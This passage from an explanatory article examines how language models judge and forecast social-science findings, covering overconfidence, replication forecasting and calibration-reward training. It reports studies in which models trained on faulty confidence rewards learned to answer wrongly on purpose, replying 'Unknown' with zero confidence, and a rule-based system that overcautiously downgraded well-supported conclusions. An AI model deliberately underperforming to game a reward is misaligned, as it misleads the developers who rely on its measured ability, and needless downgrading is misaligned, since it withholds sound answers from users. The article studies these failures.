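| One setting, economics | 36% | 56% |
| One setting, finance | 70% | 92% |
| With a related study | 70% | 69% |
| With a related study that disagrees | 47% | 36% |
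| With a falsified related result | 23% | 50% |

The economists did better on questions that required noticing that a real finding might not carry over, and much worse when the finding was false. They may have trusted the false results, as most people would trust a published study. There were too few questions to show whether economists or models are better in general. The three economists had also helped check the dataset, and many questions were outside their specialities. The low scores still suggest that even experts find it hard to guess the published direction of an effect.

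### Politically contested effects

A model's errors about the direction of an effect can also favour one political side. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the same data. They asked four language models which effect a supporter of government intervention would expect, and which a supporter of free markets would. The two expectations differed for 1,056 of the 10,490 pairs. For 878 of these, the published result matched one of the expectations.

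Thirteen commercial models got about 73% of the intervention-leaning results right and 64% of the market-leaning ones, a gap of 8.5 points. For seven open models, the gap was 14.2 points. The gap was largest on health care (20 points) and only 1 point on trade. Three of the 20 models did slightly better on market-leaning results: Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9, and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4.

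Lee and colleagues tested whether market-leaning results are just harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every question, then compared 352 questions from each side, matched by topic and difficulty. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. But GPT-5 mini had a gap of 9.7 points itself, so its ratings aren't an independent measure of difficulty.

The more serious weakness is that the answer key is uneven. Of the 878 published results, 57.7% lean towards intervention and 42.3% towards the market. A model with no political leaning could learn those proportions and guess in line with them. If it answered half of the questions correctly without guessing and chose the intervention side 57.7% of the time on the rest, it would get 79% of the intervention-leaning results right and 71% of the market-leaning ones, a gap of almost 8 points. Among the models' actual answers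 that matched either side, 59.5% leaned towards intervention, close to the share in the answer key. The three models with the best scores on contested questions (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast) had little or no gap in that direction, as you would expect if they guessed less.

But guessing in those proportions can't produce a gap above 15.4 points, and five models had larger gaps. In two Qwen models, the gap grew after Alibaba trained them to follow instructions, even though their accuracy rose. So some models probably lean towards intervention more than the answer key can account for.

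None of this shows whether the published results are right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may reflect which questions economists choose and which results journals accept. In SCORE, fewer than half of the economics papers replicated, so a model can match 84% of published directions without being right about 84% of the effects. If the literature favours intervention too much, a model that corrects for this will score lower on the test, and training a model on the published answers would teach it the same bias.

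Models can lean toward market-oriented views when their answers are compared with economists' poll responses. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 statements from the University of Chicago's polls of economists. After accounting for the content of the questions, 13 of the models agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. Several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were in both studies. A model can predict too many intervention-friendly results and still side with market-oriented economists on policy, because the polls also ask for opinions that no single study settles. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that models are left-wing or right-wing about economics.

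### Too sure, in numbers and in wording

Gürdal and Torul also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The models averaged 7.47, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Models from all five companies were more confident than the economists, with averages ranging from 6.49 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.41 for xAI's Grok 4.1. Grok matched the economists' most common answer only 45% of the time. Models did worse on statements that divided the economists. These figures don't measure calibration exactly, because the most common answer isn't always right and people and models may use a ten-point scale differently, but Grok's high confidence is hard to justify with so little agreement.

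The same models chose "strongly agree" in 0.1% of their responses, compared with 13% for the economists. Mild wording is therefore a poor sign that a model is unsure.

A summary that says nothing about confidence can still overstate a finding by leaving out its limits. If "tutoring raised scores in these schools" becomes "tutoring raises scores", a reader will take it as a general fact. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out which people it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, where one abstract said that its results had implications for government communicators, Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider a more formal style.

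Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries had one, rising to 80 when the instructions told it not to introduce inaccuracies. With the ordinary instructions, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries had one. The Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. When three systems from OpenAI and DeepSeek summarised full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for experts' summaries of the same articles.

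The counts include some harmless changes, because Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. For example, a present-tense summary of 20 consistent trials may be fine. The texts came from medical and general science journals, and the newest models date from early 2025. The problem still matters for policy, because officials would use the dropped words to see where a result came from.

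A model can also be too confident in a study because it overlooks problems reported after publication. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed articles, 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or had other serious problems, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted articles was true, and it agreed about two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, since a retracted paper can contain true claims. The failure to mention retractions is worse, because even a correct claim needs other support once its source has been retracted. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, and a newer one that searches the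 web might find the retraction notices.

### Rules that make a model too cautious

One possible remedy for overconfidence is to make the model check the limits of the evidence before it answers. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) tried this on 16 sets of AI research papers. Human checkers had labelled 96 conclusions, 61 as moderately supported and 35 as weakly supported. The system listed the gaps in each set of papers, then used fixed rules to choose one of four labels: moderate, weak, uncertain or insufficient evidence.

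It downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions, 21 of them to "insufficient evidence", and moved 33 of the 35 weak ones to that label too. Only 3% of its labels matched the human ones. Labeling every conclusion moderate would have matched 64%, and three models without such rules matched between 64% and 69%.

The rules' main fault was treating limited claims as unsupported. If a paper showed that a method worked on one benchmark, the system marked the conclusion down because nobody had tested the method in real use, even when the conclusion mentioned only that benchmark. A model that made the same mistake would answer that there was insufficient evidence that online mindset lessons raised grades in American high schools, because nobody had tried them in England, though that matters only if the question is about England.

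Fu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to find out where the caution came from. Offering "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as options accounted for about 63% of the drop in score. Telling the models about gaps in the evidence added about 1%, and the system's rules accounted for the other 36%. Part of the 63% is an artefact, because the human checkers never used the two extra labels, so any model that chose one was automatically marked wrong. When Fu and colleagues counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude did better than when it had only two labels, so its use of the extra labels was informative. The other two models didn't improve. This was a small pilot, and none of the papers were about social policy. But every study leaves something out, so a rule that lowers confidence whenever something is missing will lower it in almost every case.

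### Newer models and effect sizes

The most recent results are more encouraging. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect and give a range. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt used only results that came out after each model's training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

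On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have put half within 0.082 SD. The models' ranges were also roughly calibrated. Their 80% ranges contained about 80% of the results, and their ranges were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

Newer models may not be the main reason. Claude Opus 4.6, which often followed the contrary study in EconCausal, did nearly as well here as GPT-6 Astra, with an average squared error of 0.0226 against 0.0213. The questions also differed from those in EconCausal. Vivalt supplied a detailed plan instead of a short description, and a model could express doubt by giving a range instead of picking one of four answers. A forecast near zero was also a good answer when there was no effect, whereas in EconCausal a null effect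 was a separate category that models overlooked.

An error of 0.053 SD is small when forecasting the results of a cash grant with large effects, but it is nearly as large as the average effect in large education trials, 0.06 SD. A model's forecast for a school programme could therefore have a typical error and still not show whether the programme helps.

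## Forecasting which findings will replicate

Vivalt's models predicted results that economists had not yet published, but an official more often has a published result and must decide whether to believe it. SCORE's base rate gives every positive finding about an even chance of replicating. Researchers have tried to improve on this estimate using groups of experts, machines, and both together.

### Markets and discussion groups

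In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. Suppose a contract pays $1 and costs 60 cents. A trader who gives the study a 75% chance of replicating expects to make 15 cents on each contract, so they buy some, which pushes up the price. If trading settles at 68 cents, the group's forecast is 68%.

A structured discussion group doesn't use money. Each member makes a private estimate, the members discuss their reasons, and everyone then estimates again. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. The private first round makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the rest.

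SCORE used both methods on about 3,000 papers, through two projects called Replication Markets and repliCATS. A market normally pays its traders once the outcome is known, but the organisers expected only about 250 replications. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a partial solution called peer prediction, which rewards people based on how their answers compare with others'. This gives them a reason to take care over papers that nobody will replicate, but it can't expose a mistake that everyone makes.

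*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median AUC of 0.76 for both projects. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The markets were on the right side of 50% for 73% of claims and the discussion groups for 68%. These figures come from only 37 replications, so by a rough calculation the margin of error around an AUC of 0.76 runs from about 0.60 to 0.92. The accuracy figures are better supported, because The New York Times reports that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

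*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports less success in forecasting replications of well-known psychology studies. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). The market's forecasts were correct for 18 of the 28 studies, compared with 16 for a forecast that all of them would replicate.

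The traders also overestimated how many studies would replicate. They expected 70%, and 57% did. Their Brier score was 0.22, and overestimating by 13 percentage points accounts for 0.017 of that (the square of 0.13). Earlier markets had overestimated by 14 points on average, so anyone who knew that record could have subtracted 14 points from every price and scored about 0.20.

### SCORE's machine forecasts

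Someone has to recruit experts for every new batch of papers. Sarah Rajtmajer, who helped build an automated alternative at Pennsylvania State University, told the university's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences that human markets do well but are "expensive and slow". Teams at Penn State, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies each built an automated system for SCORE.

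All three systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not, according to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*. The teams had many expert judgements to learn from but few replication outcomes, so they trained the systems to predict what experts would say. The systems learned roughly how the experts' forecasts were distributed, but a system can learn, for example, that experts give a fifth of claims a 70% chance of replicating without learning which claims those are.

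Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained a later version of the Penn State system on actual outcomes. The system is a market whose traders are simple programs, each representing one of 402 past replications. A program buys contracts on a new claim when the claim resembles its own study across 41 features, such as the reported statistics, the journal and the authors' records. In 2023 the team tested the system on 30 SCORE claims, both with the programs trading alone and with human researchers trading alongside them.

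When only programs traded, every price ended between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market in effect predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, but only 17 did. The published prices give a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as forecasting 50% for every claim. Adding people spread the prices out but improved the score only to 0.246, and the mixed market predicted 16 claims correctly, one fewer than the programs alone. With five claims per field, the results are weak evidence for Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that mixed markets match or beat machine-only ones in most fields. The training data were also a poor fit for policy questions, because they included 252 psychology replications but only eight from sociology, five from education and two from criminology.

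### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The most informative test of machine forecasts is a public competition that the Center for Open Science opened in 2025. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, agents and older machine-learning methods. They received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and a set of new claims to score from 0 to 1 (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). For each claim, they saw the text of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and P value. This information was sometimes sparse. For example, a claim about economic conditions and attitudes to the European Union had no effect size, and its P value was given only as below 0.001.

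| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers but worse than forecasting 50% for every claim. In the second, the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%, according to the organisers' paper on the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The best models matched or beat earlier attempts to forecast the same claims, depending on the comparison. But Andrew Tyner of the Center told The New York Times in April 2026 that machine forecasting was "still not that impressive".

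Part of the improvement probably came from the training data. Before round 2 the Center released the outcomes from round 1, which came from the same programme as the new claims, so teams could learn what tended to replicate in SCORE. Seven new teams also joined, and their methods may have been better. In round 3 the claims came from a different project, and almost half the teams again did worse than the constant forecast.

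The Center judged each team by its best set of forecasts, which it could identify only after seeing the outcomes, so the results slightly overstate how well the teams forecast. The Center did not say which methods had worked best when it announced the results, and the fuller analysis it promised for autumn 2026 had not appeared by early December. The published scores alone don't show whether the better teams had stronger language models, better training data or a good formula based on P values.

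### The three parts of a Brier score

To find out whether poor scores came from weak resolution or poor calibration, the Center for Open Science divides the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the share *r* of claims that replicate. It equals *r*(1 − *r*), which is largest (0.25) when half replicate. The score falls when the forecaster separates claims that replicate from those that don't, and rises when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

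The Center published replication rates for the fifth of claims that the teams' best models rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest. From these we can estimate resolution, if we treat the middle three-fifths as one group:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom | 78% | 61% |
| Bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |
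| Uncertainty | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Resolution (estimated) | Below 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Brier score if perfectly calibrated | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.239 |

In round 2, for example, the top fifth replicated 23 percentage points more often than average and the bottom fifth 22 points less often. Squaring each gap, multiplying it by a fifth and adding the results gives a resolution of about 0.020. The middle group adds almost nothing because it replicated at close to the average rate. These estimates are slightly too low because they ignore any sorting within the groups.

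Resolution fell by half in round 3, although the Center describes the loss as modest. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank only from 45 points to 32, but resolution depends on the square of the gap.

The Center also suggests that teams expected too many claims to replicate because they had learned from earlier rounds to expect a rate of about 55%, and the true rate turned out to be 46%. Forecasts that are nine points too high on average, but otherwise sound, score worse by the square of 0.09, or about 0.008. That would raise the typical score in round 3 from 0.239 to 0.247, still just under 0.25. A team with the same error and no ability to rank the claims would have scored 0.257. The shift in the base rate can therefore account for scores a little above 0.25, but not for the much higher ones that several teams received.

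Overconfidence probably hurt those teams' scores more than the wrong base rate did. The claims with the highest forecasts replicated far less often than predicted. If a team gave a fifth of the claims a 90% chance of replicating and 61% of those replicated, that alone would add 0.017 to its score, twice as much as the wrong base rate added.

Luck matters too when there are only 41 claims. A calibrated forecaster with a long-run score of 0.23 would score above 0.25 on a set that small about one time in six. The result is still useful to a model, because a team that had started from 50% for the new field instead of 55% would have cut the amount that a wrong base rate added to its score from 0.008 to less than 0.002.

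### P values, sample size and surprise

The P value in the original paper gives forecasters much of the information they need. In earlier replication projects that Chandrashekar and colleagues cite, 74% of results with a P value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant results with higher P values.

A result with a P value of 0.05 is exactly on the threshold for significance. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a new study of the same size would reach significance half the time. But significant results tend to overstate the true effect, so the chance of replication is below 50%.

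Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, calculated how far below. They estimated the spread of true effects in three sets of experiments, using the Andrews and Kasy method to allow for publication bias, and then worked out the chance that a study of the same size would replicate each result:

| P value of the original | Economics | Psychology | Social science in *Science* and *Nature* |
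|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

An economics experiment needed a P value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating, and only three of 18 met that threshold. Actual replication projects usually use larger samples than the originals, which raises their success rates by about a third.

Vu and Faridani then turned these calculations into forecasts for 70 studies that also had prediction markets. The forecasts scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, where lower is better. That difference is too small to show that the formula beats experts, and the markets did better on the studies from *Science* and *Nature* (0.190 against 0.217). But the formula used only the reported statistics and the pattern across each field, while the traders knew the subject and could read the papers. An AI system should have to beat both the formula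 and a constant forecast of 50% before it is credited with skill at this task.

Policy research often has larger samples than laboratory experiments, and its borderline results are more likely to replicate. For economics studies with a P value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 34% chance of replication for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for quasi-experiments. Differences in sample size explain most of the variation in replication chances between fields. The higher figure for quasi-experiments doesn't make them more trustworthy about cause and effect, since biased results can replicate too.

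P values may also be less useful for ranking SCORE's claims than for ranking experiments. In a survey of many thousands of people, even a tiny difference can have a very small P value, and that difference may still vanish in another country or decade. This could be one reason teams that had the P values still failed in round 1.

Surprise is a different kind of cue, because it depends on what was known before the study. Suppose two studies each had a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, and both report a significant effect in the predicted direction, with identical statistics. A false claim has a 2.5% chance of producing such a result. If the first claim was plausible, with a 50% chance of being true before the study, the result raises that chance to 89%. If the second was surprising, with a 10% chance of being true, the result raises it only to 47%.

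A language model that has read widely should be able to judge how surprising a finding is. Most of the human traders in the study by Chakravorti and colleagues said they relied on their prior beliefs about each claim, yet the formula, which did not use such beliefs, did about as well as the markets. Either the experts' sense of surprise added little, or their general optimism cancelled out what it added.

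Some of the other cues are risky to use. If a model learns that papers by well-known authors replicate more often, it will mark down good work by unknown authors. Researchers can also easily imitate superficial signs of quality once they know a model rewards them.

### Have the models seen the answers?

A model can appear to forecast replication outcomes when it is recalling them. The Challenge's first two rounds were fairly safe from this because the Center had not published the SCORE outcomes when teams submitted their forecasts. The round 2 deadline was 7 January 2026, about three months before the results appeared in *Nature*. If a model trained after that publication scores well on the same claims, the score would be weak evidence that it can forecast.

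Older replication projects are worse test material because people have discussed them online for years, so models may remember the results. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used 14 studies from a project published in 2018. They had GPT-4o and three small open models answer as if they were participants, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. Their best headline result was an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines how many of the replicable studies a method finds with how often it is right when it calls a study replicable.) Even with possible help from memory, the simulations did no better than predicting that every study would replicate, which would have scored 0.78 because nine of the 14 did.

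Those models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a test of the newest ones on replication outcomes they could not have seen. The closest evidence is Vivalt's study of effect sizes. Vivalt also cites a report that AI models have probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a general forecasting test. It would therefore be unsurprising if a current model matched SCORE's experts. A fair test would need new replications, with forecasts recorded before anyone knew the results.

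### What a score of 0.20 would allow

After round 2, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. If half of all claims replicate and a calibrated model sorts them into the same three groups as before, a score of 0.20 means that 85% of the top fifth replicate, 50% of the middle group and 15% of the bottom fifth.

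Suppose a government department has 100 findings, each from a single study, and can only follow up 20. If it picked 20 at random, about ten would replicate. If it picked the 20 with the highest forecasts, about 17 would. It could also stop citing the 20 with the lowest forecasts until someone had checked them. But it would have learned nothing useful about the 60 in the middle, or about whether any of the policies would work locally.

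Nobody knows how far below 0.20 a forecaster could score, because whether a replication succeeds depends partly on chance. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. Suppose a forecaster knew which claims were real but not how each replication would turn out. If replications detect 90% of real effects and 53% of claims are real, as in one of the earlier estimates from SCORE, the best possible score is about 0.06. If they detect 65% and 74% of claims are real, it is about 0.17. (Knowing the size of each effect would allow a lower score.) In the second case, 0.20 would already be close to the limit, and much of the remaining error would come from chance in the replication results.

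The department would do better to pay for replications of the findings that matter most among the 60 in the middle. Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero for an economics experiment with a P value of 0.05. One successful replication of the same size cuts that chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%, because a study that small often misses real effects.

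## Training with rewards for calibrated confidence

People who ask a chatbot about a finding rarely know the chatbot's track record, so they can't correct for its overconfidence. It would be better if training gave the model the right degree of doubt. Much of the training that has made models better at reasoning works against this.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

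Suppose a model has to say whether a job-training scheme raised employment, lowered it or made no difference. It gives "raised" a 40% chance of being right, "no difference" 35% and "lowered" 25%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering "raised" earns 0.4 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. This reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance, however unsure the model is. A guess earns the same reward whether the model says it is 40% or 99% sure, so training with this reward neither encourages overstated confidence nor corrects it.

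*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, create the same incentive. The argument first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

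Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. That is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions explained the scoring, but all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

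As a simple safeguard, the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers conflicted. This lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it, but it raised the score when errors carried a stated penalty.

Penalties of this kind teach a model when to decline to answer. But if an official asks about tutoring and the model has good grounds for 70% confidence, it should say so rather than reply "I don't know." Training therefore also has to reward the model for stating calibrated probabilities.

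### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

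*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The stated confidence affects only (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model earns most by stating the true chance. It then earns *p*² on average. That is larger for likelier answers, so the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer. For the job-training question:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
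|---|---|---|
| "Raised" (40% likely) | 40% | 0.16 |
| "Raised" | 90% | −0.09 |
| "No difference" (35% likely) | 35% | 0.12 |
| Something known to be wrong | 0% | 0 |

Squaring weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to the squared one.

Other proper scoring rules can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best guess. A logarithmic rule adds ln *q* to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) to the reward for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. If a model's best guess has a 50% chance of being right, it maximizes its expected reward for that guess by stating 50% confidence. The reward is then 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 if the guess is right and −0.69 if it is wrong, an average of −0.19. But if the model gives an answer it knows to be wrong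 and states zero confidence, the reward is ln 1, which is 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026) that this holds whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Many honest answers about policy fall below that, including the roughly even chance that a published finding will replicate. The Brier version is safe only if the squared error counts no more than correctness. If it counts twice as much, an honest answer earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50%.

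### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make the answers uncertain. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a separate model trained to judge whether the answers from the ordinary reinforcement learning model were right. They also tested all the versions on six sets of questions not used in training, which covered trivia, maths, science and common sense.

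| | Untrained | Ordinary rewards | Ordinary rewards and separate judge | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 40% | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar: accuracy | 53% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Unfamiliar: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar: AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

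Calibration error here is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The part of the Brier score with the same name squares those gaps. AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

After ordinary training, the model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers. This happens when a model gives about 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR lowered the score to 0.21 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of that gain came from calibration, because a model with the same accuracy that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. The rest came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which is harder.

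Training with the reward improved calibration more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis.

A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar questions. The separate judge matched RLCR's calibration on maths and ranked answers better there, but its error on unfamiliar questions was 0.33. So RLCR transferred better than the judge in both experiments, but its confidence on unfamiliar questions was off by 21 to 25 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model could give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

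### Models that learned to fail on purpose

Tan and colleagues tested whether models really exploit a bad reward. They trained three small models with different reward functions. With a calibration penalty and no reward for being right, Qwen 2.5 (3B) fell to almost zero accuracy on every set of questions. Adding a reward for right answers helped only when the penalty was mild enough. The table gives the same model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing:

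| Reward for confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Squared error, counted double | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Logarithmic, at about a fifth of the weight | 63% | 42% | 21% |

The relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts, because honest answers to those questions get the least reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. The logarithmic reward reduced accuracy much less on two of the other question sets, so a developer who tested a faulty reward on a task like these could conclude that it was harmless.

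A reward that is sound in theory can still produce poor results. Training with one reward function that passed Tan and colleagues' mathematical test cut accuracy on easy problems in a difficult maths set from 53% to 33%. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and the trained models mostly leaned towards one or the other as intended. A developer could use this to offset a known bias, but it could also make a model underconfident about well-supported claims.

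### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) therefore had models rate their confidence in their reasoning and in their answer separately. The reward penalises the gap between the two ratings when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in both the reasoning and the answer when the answer is wrong.

After training on maths, this version of Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. AUC was 0.54 with both methods, so the confidence was closer to the right level but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. With the newer Qwen3-8B, AUC rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

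The extra penalties may explain the lower error, because they reward a model for understating its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40%. The bias shrinks with smaller weights. This understatement partly offsets the overconfidence that models usually show on new tasks, but it would worsen calibration on questions where they are already underconfident.

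Lee and Lee also found that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues' results suggest. A Llama model got 59.5% of maths questions right after ordinary training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after training with the new reward. The derivation of *p*² shows which behaviour gets the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

### Several answers, each with a probability

A single answer with a single confidence level is poorly suited to a question about the size of an effect. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give several different answers and a probability for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities. In one example, for a patient with a fever who was coughing blood, the model gave probabilities of 40% for tuberculosis, 30% for pneumonia and 30% for bronchitis.

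On medical cases with more than one acceptable diagnosis, the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three rose to 0.77, from 0.65 for an RLCR model asked three times. But the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to 43%. Both measures improved on programming tasks, so the loss isn't inevitable, but someone who reads only the first answer could be worse off.

A model trained this way could divide the possible effects of a tutoring scheme into a loss, a gain below 0.1 SD, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 SD and a larger gain, and assign each a probability. The reward would have to change first, because it treats all wrong answers alike. If the true gain were 0.09 SD, the reward would penalize a model that assigned some probability to a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 SD as much as one that assigned the same probability to a loss.

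### Teaching the number directly

Supervised methods train only the model's confidence, not its answers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer a question, then reads the probability the model gives to each confidence from 0 to 100. Training lowers the average squared error of those 101 numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer was wrong, for example, training moves probability from numbers like 95 towards numbers like 5. The model can't improve its score by answering badly on purpose, because the answer is already fixed when its confidence is trained.

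They trained three small models on HotpotQA and tested them on four unfamiliar sets of questions:

| Calibration error | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The method requires few resources and is clearly useful for Llama, but Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on. A developer would have to test the method on each new model.

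### A low calibration error can hide poor resolution

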